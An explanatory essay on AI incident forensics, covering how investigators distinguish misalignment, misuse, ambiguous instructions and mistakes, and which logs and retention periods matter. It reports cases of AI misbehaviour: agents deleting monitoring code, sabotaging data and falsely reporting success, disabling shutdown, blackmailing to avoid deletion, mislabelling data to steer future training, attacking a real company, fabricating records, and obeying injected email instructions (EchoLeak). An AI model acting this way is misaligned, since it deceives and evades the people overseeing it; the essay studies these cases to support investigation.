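# Establishing what caused an AI incident, years after it happened

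## What is an AI incident, and what would it mean to know the truth about one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, either because of a fault in the system or because of the way people built or used it. AI forensics is a young field that studies what caused such incidents. Researchers use the term model forensics for the narrower question of why a model took a particular action. Both borrow from accident investigation and computer forensics, but the software they study is unusual because it learned its behaviour from data, may act differently on a second run, and often produces a fluent written account of its reasons that may not be accurate.

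The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* opens with an AI company discovering that one of its models has deleted the code that monitors the model's actions. The deletion could be sabotage, or a clumsy attempt to make a program respond faster by removing code the model took to be useless. The missing code looks the same either way, but the remedies differ greatly. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

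### The parts of the case

Suppose the story began when a programmer at the company asked a model to make a slow program run faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines a model as a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content. This model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, rather than from written rules about when to delete a file. Training set those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. A developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment during or after training. One checkpoint deleted the monitoring code, and a month later the company may well have had a different one in service under the same product name.

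A model on its own only produces output. To delete anything, it has to be part of an agent, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes as an AI system that accomplishes tasks by interacting with the world autonomously. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser and feeds the results back in. So "the agent deleted the monitor" is shorthand for the model writing a delete command, the scaffolding running it, and the computer returning a message that the file was gone.

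Before the programmer's request, the model received a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer or the company deploying the model. It might describe the model as a coding assistant and instruct it to keep all tests passing. Between the request and the deletion, the model probably wrote a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before and between actions. Here it might have written that the logging module adds a delay to every call and that nothing seems to depend on it. The transcript is the ordered record of the whole run, including the instructions, the reasoning, the commands and their output.

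The chain of thought mentions delay, but delay may not have been the reason, or the only one, because models do not always write down everything that affects what they do. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, acknowledged this in September 2026 when it assessed several incidents of its own. An investigator has to treat the chain of thought as evidence that is useful but open to challenge.

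### What counts as an incident

The most widely quoted definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote it for the organisation. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm:

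- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where property takes in financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

The wording is broad on purpose. "Use" includes deliberate misuse and uses the developer never intended, and "development" means that a model can cause an incident before anyone outside the company has touched it. The definition is based on harm and leaves the cause open. A model that sabotages its owner, a criminal who uses a model against a victim and a program that fails because of an ordinary bug can all produce an AI incident, so a later investigator can't tell from the label alone which of them happened.

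The deleted monitor may not qualify as an incident. If the company restored the file within the hour and nothing went wrong in the meantime, the event was a near miss. Perset and Aranda class near misses separately, as "AI hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the agent went on to wipe a customer's records while nobody was watching, the harm to property makes it an incident. Other definitions count near misses as incidents. The entry on incident reporting in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, covers failures and misuse that were only "potentially harmful".

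### Three questions

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides reconstruction into the questions of what the system did, why it did so, and who or what is responsible. An inquiry can answer one of these questions without answering the next.

The first question concerns matters of record, such as which command removed the monitoring code, when, from which machine, and whether anyone approved it. An investigator with a complete transcript can often answer it in an afternoon. The third depends on law, contracts and a judgement about who should have foreseen what, so people can still dispute it when they agree on every fact. Most of what follows concerns the second question, because remedies depend on it and the records alone seldom answer it.

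Establishing why an incident happened is hard partly because there is more than one true answer. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from aviation and sort the causes into three groups. The group closest to the harm is what they call cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. The next is features of the situation, such as an instruction that stressed speed and left out monitoring, or a tool that let the agent delete files it had no need to touch. The furthest from the harm is features of the system itself, including the data and feedback that trained the model. In the example, causes from all three groups could be present at once, and different people could address them. The programmer can write a clearer request and the deploying company can withdraw the permission, but only the developer can change the training.

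A deeper problem is that nobody can look up the right answer. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on investigating whether a model's bad behaviour reflects bad intent, starts by acknowledging that researchers have no ground truth about why a model acts. Its standard of proof is convergence, meaning that several independent experiments support the same explanation. For the deleted monitor, investigators would derive predictions from each explanation and test them on the saved model. If the agent wanted speed, it should leave the monitor alone once the monitor causes no delay, and it should be about as ready to delete other slow code. If it was evading oversight, removing the delay should make little difference to whether it deletes the monitor. In this sense, knowing the truth about the incident means knowing what would have made the model act differently.

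Some researchers doubt that a model has reasons in the human sense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits Jack Lindsey with the worry that one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. "Did the model know it was doing wrong?" might then have no single answer. The essay therefore defines a motivation modestly, as a simple factor that helps to explain what the model does across many situations. This seems reasonable, because it gives up any claim about the model's inner life but still helps to forecast what the model will do next time, which someone choosing a remedy needs to know.

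First impressions have been wrong in both directions. The same essay collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation, and one of them resembles the case of the deleted monitor. Models working on mathematics problems disabled the mechanism for shutting them down, even when told not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the instructions made the priority clear, the behaviour disappeared. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often the innocent explanation is right. Anthropic's 2026 incidents went the other way. The company first described them as closer to operational failures and later found misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend.

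### Why the answer may come years late

Sometimes nobody notices an AI incident when it happens. Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and a week later reported three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The company missed a fourth incident, from January, and found it only in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. The gap was only seven months because the transcripts still existed and someone went back to read them.

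Secrecy adds further delay, since the company that holds the records usually decides who reads them. In a letter of 2 September, Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for in August (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). A week later the company published one transcript and announced that the evaluator METR would have wide access to the others. Such records may stay private for much longer when no legislator asks for them.

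Lawsuits can both delay and force the disclosure of what happened in an incident, as a car crash in Florida shows. In April 2019 a Tesla struck a young couple beside a parked truck in Key Largo, killing one and badly injuring the other. The driver was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a dropped phone. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Failure and Data Suppression Lead to Fatal Crash* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, attributes deaths and injuries directly to the malfunction and use of Tesla's system. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, published in the Washington Post, reports that the plaintiffs spent years asking for the "collision snapshot", the record of what the car's cameras had detected. Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the car's Autopilot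 computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept it all that time, and a hacker they had hired found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents.

The snapshot established that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and was planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. The two sides still disagreed about who was to blame. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the snapshot proved the driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. In 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and responsible for $243 million in damages, and Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose.

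Methods also improve, so later investigators may be able to explain an incident that earlier ones could not. Anthropic changed its account of its own incidents within about six weeks, after rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts and examining their internal activity. An investigator in 2030 will presumably have better versions of both techniques, but will be able to use them only if the model is still available.

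By then the company may have retired the model, but the cause still matters to the people the incident harmed, since liability can depend on a fact that surfaces six years later. Knowing the cause can also help the company fix later models, which often inherit the training methods of earlier ones. When Anthropic put two newer models through a simulated version of its worst incident, they took harmful actions less often than the original had, but still at rates the company called concerning. An old incident is also a way to check a company's earlier promises. Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, which is a reason to reread what the company concluded from those audits about other models. It would matter just as much to learn that the monitor was deleted by mistake, because a company that had spent years guarding against sabotage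 could then put that effort elsewhere.

### What decays and what can be kept

All of this depends on what evidence survives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI investigation by how fast it disappears. The contents of the chips' working memory, which include the model's internal activity as it runs, disappear fastest, and the next request may overwrite them. The exact text the model was given when it acted, including the system prompt, the request and any retrieved documents in order, is almost as fragile. It is usually lost once the request ends unless someone recorded it at the time.

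Logs last longer if they exist, which often depends on whether anyone had switched them on. The documents an agent consults and the notes it keeps survive in a changed form, because people and programs keep editing them. Weights and training data are the most stable. A company can store a checkpoint for as long as it likes. If it records a digital fingerprint of the file, it can show years later that nobody has altered it.

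However, the developer holds most of the stable evidence and has its own interest in the answer. Someone harmed by an agent may have a few screenshots, and the firm that deployed it may have logs, but the developer keeps the weights, which could best explain the behaviour. It may also update or retire the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which an AI financial adviser steers clients towards a fraudulent product and three parties investigate. The developer identifies a cause with high confidence, and the deploying firm does so with medium confidence. The regulator has only outputs and a version number, and it learns that the model has already changed, so it can reach only a low-confidence finding.

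Human memory can't replace recorded data. The Tesla technician who handled the Florida car's parts for the police in 2019 later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but the company withdrew that testimony when other evidence contradicted it. Powering on the computer could start automatic updates that put the stored data at risk.

For the deleted monitor, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls for at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files the agent was working on. Without the snapshot, nobody can check whether the monitoring code was slow, or whether its first line was a warning not to remove it. Even with both, an exact replay may be impossible if the agent had been exchanging data with live internet services, since those will have changed. The essay suggests having a language model simulate the missing replies, which would let the experiment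 run but add doubt about whether the agent is responding to the same situation.

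## How do misalignment, misuse, an ambiguous instruction and a mistake differ as explanations?

If the company in the deleted-monitor case kept both the transcript and the checkpoint, its investigators can test four explanations. The model may have known that nobody wanted the monitor gone and deleted it anyway, which is misalignment in the narrow sense. Someone may have got the model to delete it, by asking outright or by planting instructions in a file the model would read, which is misuse. The programmer's request may have been ambiguous, so that "remove whatever slows this down" could reasonably include the monitor. Or the model may have made a mistake and deleted the monitor without realising that anything depended on it.

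Three of these terms come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that groups risks by the protection they require. In misuse the adversary is the user, in misalignment it is the model, and in a mistake there is no adversary. The paper's fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that build up among many people and systems without any single one being at fault, and it rarely applies to an incident such as one deleted file. The paper has no separate heading for ambiguous instructions, but adding one is useful because the person who wrote the instruction can usually fix the problem without changing the model.

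An investigator rarely knows at the start which explanation is right. AI Investigations, an online handbook for investigating AI incidents, therefore uses the same procedure for every case and has investigators classify the incident from what they find. The procedure works because each cause would leave different traces.

| Explanation | In the prompts | In the reasoning | When someone clarifies the instruction | When someone removes planted text |
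|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (narrow sense) | A clear rule or obvious wish that the model went against | Signs that the model recognised the conflict, perhaps with a plan to hide the action | Often continues, but may stop if the new wording leaves no excuse | No change |
| Misuse | A harmful request, or hostile instructions in an email, web page or file | The model treats the harmful goal as its task | Depends on which instruction wins | Stops, if the planted text was the cause |
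| Ambiguous instruction | Conflicting rules, or a term with two fair readings | The model settles on one reading, sometimes after weighing both | Stops | No change |
| Mistake | Clear instructions, but a missing or false fact | A false belief about what the action would do | Continues, unless the new wording supplies the fact | No change |

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that comes close to a pure case of misalignment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that objected to an experiment. The project lead had overruled its objections. In its reasoning, the model noted that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it had to intervene subtly. It replaced the experiment's data with zeros, then reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the lead asked whether the summary had left anything out.

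In another of their simulations, a fictional company founder misused OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to hide a fraud. He asked it to tidy a spreadsheet by deleting a line that recorded a $35,000 transfer to his own account, and the model did it. In a different run of the same scenario, the model acted against its user by passing the facts to a lawyer and warning the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. So an investigator can't work out what happened on a given day from how the model behaved on another.

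An ambiguous instruction is often a more ordinary explanation. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for "a concise summary", which people will interpret differently, with a request for three sentences. In another of their examples, a car dealership's system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman, and a customer asks it to research something unrelated. The two instructions conflict, and nobody has told the model which takes priority.

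In February 2026, an agent deleted much of the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, who had told it not to act. This may have been a mistake. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model wide access to a person's accounts and files. The usual explanation is that the software condensed the earlier conversation to save space and lost the instruction. However, AI Investigations points out that this is the operator's own reconstruction and that nobody else examined it. A lost instruction alone also doesn't explain why the agent ignored commands to stop.

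### The dispute over "misalignment"

Investigators can agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions, because researchers use "misalignment" in different ways. AI Investigations counts at least five competing uses of "agentic misalignment" among AI companies, security firms and critics.

Under the strictest definition considered here, from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a bad action is misalignment only if the model knew it violated the user's intent and took it anyway. The essay takes its terms from Shah and colleagues, whose short definition also requires that the model cause harm knowingly, though they use "knowingly" in an unusual sense. In their longer definition, a model is misaligned if its output causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the model or its training that the model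 could in principle predict. The model doesn't have to be able to put it into words. It is enough that researchers could detect it by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity.

Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment counts many things as knowledge that most people would not. They compare this to counting a person's unconscious biases among the things the person knows. Under their definition, a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned. So is a trading model that believes its fraud is legitimate, because training rewarded undetected fraud. They reserve "mistake" for harm that depends on something outside the model, such as a joke about death told to a user who, unknown to the model, is at a funeral.

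The two definitions also differ in that the essay's refers to what the user wanted, while Shah and colleagues' refers to what the developer wanted. In the fraud simulation, the model that deleted the spreadsheet line did what its user wanted, but OpenAI's published rules required it to refuse. The model that warned the investors broke those rules too, since they forbid it to act as an enforcer of the law.

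In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic counted recklessness and biased reasoning as forms of misalignment. That definition affects how to classify the behavior of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. The model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing, has a section on these "overly aggressive actions". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes them among its ten cases with benign explanations, on the grounds that the model was overzealous in pursuing what the user had asked for. Anthropic's September assessment cites reckless conduct by the same model, such as searching low-level process data for users' passwords, as an earlier example of misalignment. Both accounts describe a model that was too eager to finish, but they differ over whether that eagerness is a benign explanation or a fault in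 the model's values.

One of the 2026 incidents is also hard to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a security exercise. It recognised that the company was real but reasoned that it must be part of the exercise. On the strict definition, this was a mistake or the result of an ambiguous instruction, since the prompt didn't specify which systems were in bounds. On the wider definition, it was misalignment, because the model almost never asked whether it had permission. When Anthropic reran the model with a banner forbidding access, the share of runs in which it acted against the company fell from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and a blunter note from the operator reduced it to zero. This is decent evidence that the model sincerely believed the company was part of the exercise, but it doesn't settle whether a sincere belief that the model never checked should count as misalignment.

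The strict and wide definitions are both valid, but they suit different purposes. Deciding whether a model is working against its owners requires the strict one, while someone deciding whether to trust it with a live network has good reason to prefer the wide one. The preferred definition may change over time, so a report that records only the verdict will be hard to use later. If the report sets out what the model knew, what it could have checked and whether it hid anything, a later reader can apply either definition.

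### Causes that combine

The four explanations can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which is both misalignment and misuse. Ezell and colleagues' scheme suits such cases better than a single verdict because investigators use it to look for what contributed at each of three levels.

The system factors that Ezell and colleagues list include training data, feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. The contextual factors include the agent's task, its tools and the information it could reach. Cognitive errors may be failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice. For instance, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook a page that already exists or fail to understand that a subscription has to bill the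 customer repeatedly. It might also build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or leave out the code that handles errors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it thinks as a person would.

One analysis examines EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Security researchers discovered that an attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the hostile text nor caught the confidential data on its way out. The contextual factor was an email from a stranger in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error was that Copilot obeyed the instructions. Changing any one of these should have prevented the leak. "Misuse" is therefore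 a true explanation, but an investigation that stopped there would leave the weak filter in place for the next attacker.

It remains unclear whether, at the last step, Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests or recognised them and complied anyway. The first would be a mistake, while the second would be closer to misalignment. Ezell and colleagues conclude that no one can tell which happened from public accounts of the flaw, and that an investigator would need the logs, the model's reasoning and Microsoft's record of changes to its defences.

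Causes can also combine within one level. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company hypothesized that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the flattery. An investigator who tested each change separately might have ruled them all out.

AI Investigations criticises the framework for leaving out cases in which a system pursues its own goal, and for giving no method for weighing rival hypotheses. The second criticism is fair, but the first is only partly fair, because the framework's list of cognitive errors includes an agent that tries to manipulate a customer into buying something. Still, the framework puts that agent in the same category as one that misread a page, although the remedies for the two have little in common. The framework is most useful for collecting possible causes,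 which investigators then have to test against each other.

### When alarming behaviour had a milder cause

Such tests have often favoured an innocent explanation. The models that disabled their own shutdown mechanism stopped doing so once the instructions made the priority clear, so theirs was a case of ambiguity. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a similar finding by Singh about Gemini 3 Pro. The model was told to use only one tool, but it broke this rule when the tool malfunctioned. The violations stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

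Other cases look more like mistakes. According to the same essay, Anthropic's testers planted false and defamatory material about the company in the web results that Claude Opus 4.5 was reading, and the model responded by fabricating search results. It had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and its training had taught it to ignore such attacks. The model was therefore not trying to deceive on Anthropic's behalf, as it had first appeared, but a real user would still have received invented results.

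The best-known example is blackmail. In simulations, some models threatened to expose a person to prevent their own deletion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Hopman and colleagues removed one line from the prompt, which told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 percent to 18 percent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate. The line in the prompt evidently caused much of the blackmail. But it never mentioned blackmail, and the model sometimes resorted to blackmail without it, so the result does not rule out misalignment.

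A behaviour can also stop after an instruction is clarified even though the wording never caused it. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. They had to label whether the other model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt said that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. Under a stricter definition that counted any refusal as non-compliance, whatever the reason, the figure fell to 6.7 percent.

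The researchers also kept the vague definition but reversed the consequence, so that the developer would train against transcripts labelled "compliant" instead. The error rate fell to 16.7 percent. The definition was equally vague both times, so vagueness can't account for the difference, although an investigator with only the earlier evidence would have blamed it. The model was choosing labels partly for their effect on future training, and some models stated this in their written reasoning. The model still didn't cooperate under the stricter definition. In about three-quarters of attempts it now returned no valid label, mostly as a deliberate refusal.

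Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tests, which limits what it can show about real incidents. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for failures, adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and could not rule out that the models recognised a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and remarked in 12 of the 20 that it might be under evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment about as often when it made this remark (7 of 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 of 8), but there were too few runs to conclude much.

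The objection also applies to the reassuring results. A researcher who adds a contrived line to a prompt can later remove it and watch the behaviour fade, but a working agent's prompt may contain no such line.

Real incidents have not provided better evidence so far. AI Investigations covers three, including one from July 2025 in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, and it fabricated records. This could be concealment or a series of errors. The handbook found no published formal investigation of any of the three incidents.

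### How much one test should change the verdict

Without reliable base rates, investigators have to use their judgement to estimate how probable each explanation is, then say how much each test result changes that estimate. They can calculate the change with Bayes' rule. For each of the four explanations, they multiply its prior (how probable it seemed before the test) by its likelihood (how probable the test result would be if that explanation were true). They then divide each product by the sum of all four products to get the posterior, the explanation's probability after the test.

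Suppose the model in the deleted-monitor case keeps deleting the monitor in reruns, but stops when investigators add a sentence saying which code it may remove. The figures below are invented for illustration, and they assume that just one of the four explanations is the main cause.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood that the deletion stops | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 5% | 0.2 | 0.010 | 2% |
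| Misuse | 15% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 12% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 50% | 0.9 | 0.450 | 72% |
| Mistake | 30% | 0.3 | 0.090 | 14% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.625 | 100% |

Ambiguity gains the most probability because it made the result most likely. The likelihood under a mistake is 0.3 because the new sentence might happen to supply the fact the model was missing. The likelihood under misalignment is 0.2 because a model with a bad motive may behave once it no longer has an excuse, much as Mythos Preview mostly stopped giving the wrong label.

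If the deletions had continued, each likelihood would be one minus the figure in the table. Mistake would then lead with 56 percent, followed by misuse with 20, ambiguity with 13 and misalignment with 11. A failed clarification would therefore double the probability of misalignment but leave it less likely than the other three. The results also depend on the priors. Someone who began with misalignment at 30 percent, and scaled the other three down in proportion, would still put it at about 12 percent after the deletions stopped. Two careful people can see the same experiment and differ sixfold on the probability of misalignment, the most serious possibility, so there is good reason to write the priors down.

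All of this requires the original prompt. Without it, investigators have no wording to clarify, and their estimates stay at 5 percent for misalignment, 15 for misuse, 50 for ambiguity and 30 for mistake. They could write a substitute from the programmer's memory, but then the deletions might stop only because the substitute differs from the original. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the substitute lacks whatever mattered in the original, and that if it does, the deletions stop 60 percent of the time under every explanation. The four likelihoods of the deletions stopping then move closer together, to 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45. If the deletions do stop, the estimate for ambiguity is now 61 percent instead of 72, and the estimate for mistake is 22 percent instead of 14.

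Losing the saved input matters more if the true cause was misuse. Suppose the input contains a planted instruction, and that removing it would stop the deletions 95 percent of the time if misuse was the cause and 2 percent of the time otherwise. If the deletions stop, the probability of misuse rises from 12 percent to about 87 percent. Without the saved input, nobody would know there was anything to remove. The programmer never saw the planted line, so no reconstruction from memory would include it, and the web page or file that carried it may have changed since.

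## Which logs does an investigator need, and how long do they last?

The saved input is one of several records that could settle the case of the deleted monitor. Ezell and colleagues group these records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools, and match each item to the kind of cause it can reveal. Most of the items can also help distinguish between misalignment, misuse, an ambiguous instruction and a mistake, although few can do so alone.

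### What each record can establish

An activity log records all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. The user's prompt can reveal open misuse or an ambiguous request. To rule out instructions planted in outside text, an investigator also needs every piece of outside text the model read, as it stood at the time, because any missing page could have contained them.

An agent's reasoning trace is often the best evidence of a mistake or of misalignment. If the agent deleted a file, for example, the trace may contain the false belief that led to the deletion or a plan to hide it. A trace with neither proves little, but the record of what the agent did next can help. An agent that listed the deleted file in its closing summary was probably not trying to hide the deletion.

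Scaffolding logs show what reached the model. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. Without the scaffolding log, the agent would appear to have ignored errors it never received. Timestamps can likewise show that an agent didn't disobey an instruction, for example because the programmer typed "stop" two seconds after the delete command ran.

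System documentation rarely shows which of the four explanations is correct, but it can show how far the problem extends. If the deletions began the day after an update, a change log would point investigators to the new training data or scaffolding code, and other customers probably have the same fault. Investigators also need the exact model version, the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies between runs) to rerun the model under the same conditions, but these details prove nothing by themselves.

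Tool records can explain how an ordinary error did so much damage. They include the tool's version, its instructions, the permissions the agent held and any errors the tool returned. If the instructions wrongly described a command as safe, a careful person could have made the same mistake as the agent. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If an agent appears to have bought ten kettles, its user may have left nine in the cart before the agent added one. A log of the agent's session may miss such earlier actions. For example, screenshots from a browsing agent may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

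Few companies will keep all of this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the message history and a snapshot of the files as the minimum. The snapshot is easier to undervalue. In one study the essay describes, a coding model sometimes bypassed a check instead of fixing the errors the check had found. When the researchers reduced the number of errors in the files, the model bypassed the check less often, which suggested that it was avoiding work. They could not have run that test with the message history alone.

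Someone also has to capture the evidence in time. AI Investigations warns that stopping an agent destroys evidence. It recommends first revoking the agent's credentials, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing the process only as a last resort. It found no standard for preserving an agent's session state or the contents of its context window at the moment of failure.

### Why prompts and published rules need dates

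In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to a change in Grok's system prompt, which xAI said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

An investigator who found only the conversations years later would have good reason to suspect slanted training data. If they reran the saved model with an older or newer system prompt, the remarks would probably not appear, and they might attribute the episode to chance. The May prompt provides a much simpler explanation, that the model was following an instruction. This counts heavily against misalignment in the narrow sense. It doesn't establish whether the person who wrote the instruction was misusing the system or had worded it badly, perhaps intending the response only for users who raised the subject. To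 find out, the investigator would need to know who made the change, who approved it and what they wanted. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, call this the organisational context and list approval pathways and design changes made after release among the records worth preserving.

An investigator may judge the same response differently depending on its date. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, telling it never to describe supposed events after its training cutoff as unverified or as rumours. If Claude had dismissed a true story about such an event as a rumour in August, that would have been a mistake caused by missing information. By October, the same response would have violated a clear instruction. Anthropic publishes dated notes on the system prompts for its own apps, so an outsider can check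 which version applied. But a business that reaches the model through the application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to it, usually writes its own system prompt, and nobody else may have a copy.

The same applies to the rules companies publish for their models' behaviour. In the simulated fraud described earlier, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's rules by deleting the incriminating line for its user. An investigator who judged the case by a later edition might find a clear prohibition where the original was ambiguous, or the reverse. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports link to archived copies of public tool documentation from the date of the incident, and the same practice would work for behaviour rules.

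### How long the companies keep transcripts

The main providers publish limits on how long they store user inputs and model replies. The limits for consumers appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Those for businesses and developers appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and the developer documentation of OpenAI and of Google Cloud. The table gives the standard periods in 2026. Every provider makes exceptions where the law requires longer storage.

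| Provider | Service | Ordinary traffic | Flagged or reviewed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude apps for consumers | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security reasons, with no stated limit |
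| Google | Gemini apps | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; temporary chats 72 hours | Chats read by human reviewers, up to 3 years |
| Anthropic | Claude API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Longer if needed to prevent harm, with no stated limit |
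| Google | Gemini API for developers | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google | Google Cloud, most Google models | No routine abuse log | Prompts up to 90 days |

Flagged conversations are kept much longer, which probably favours evidence of misuse. Anthropic keeps text for two years when its classifiers, programs that screen traffic automatically, flag a conversation as violating its usage policy. The classifiers are meant to detect things like a criminal's request for malware, but a session in which a model deletes a monitor while tidying up code may look like any other coding session. Transcripts that could reveal a mistake or a misaligned model are therefore more likely to be deleted after 30 days.

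Since June 2026, Anthropic has designated some of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and its successors, as "Covered Models". *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for them, which is the maximum for other models on the API. Anthropic says the longer retention is needed because some attacks show up only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Google Cloud likewise logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use certain Anthropic and OpenAI models through its platform. A month is long enough to catch an attack campaign in progress, but logs deleted after a month can't help an investigation that starts a year later.

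### Zero data retention

Many businesses have arranged for the provider to keep even less. Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither the request nor the answer once it has responded. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff can't review the content. With zero data retention on, OpenAI's API doesn't save a response even if the customer's software requests storage.

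Some data is kept even under a zero data retention arrangement. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged text for up to two years, and the arrangement doesn't cover features that need storage to work. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If an agent runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, the container's data can remain for up to 30 days, but Anthropic stores none of the conversation that led the agent to write the code. An investigator could then have the agent's work without its instructions or reasoning. With xAI, the customer's audit log keeps administrative events, such as the creation of an access key, but not requests and responses.

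Under a zero-retention arrangement, the customer's own copy of the logs may be the only one. A provider can end the arrangement when it suspects serious trouble. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer and to keep and review the traffic that its classifiers flag. Those records could help an investigator establish what the customer's agent did afterwards, but they would not include the run that raised the suspicion.

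### What is left after a month, a year and five years

Suppose a firm uses a coding agent through a provider's API, the agent destroys a client's records, and no classifier flags the run. Anthropic and OpenAI will normally delete the text of the run within 30 days, and Google's API for developers will keep it for 55 days. The main exceptions are services designed to store data, such as Anthropic's hosted agent service, which keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Once the provider has deleted its copy, the firm has only the logs it kept itself.

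After a year, Anthropic would still have the text if its classifiers had flagged the run. Google Cloud's 90-day logs would be gone. Consumers are better off than businesses at this point because their Claude and ChatGPT chats stay in their accounts until they delete them, and their Gemini chats last another six months by default.

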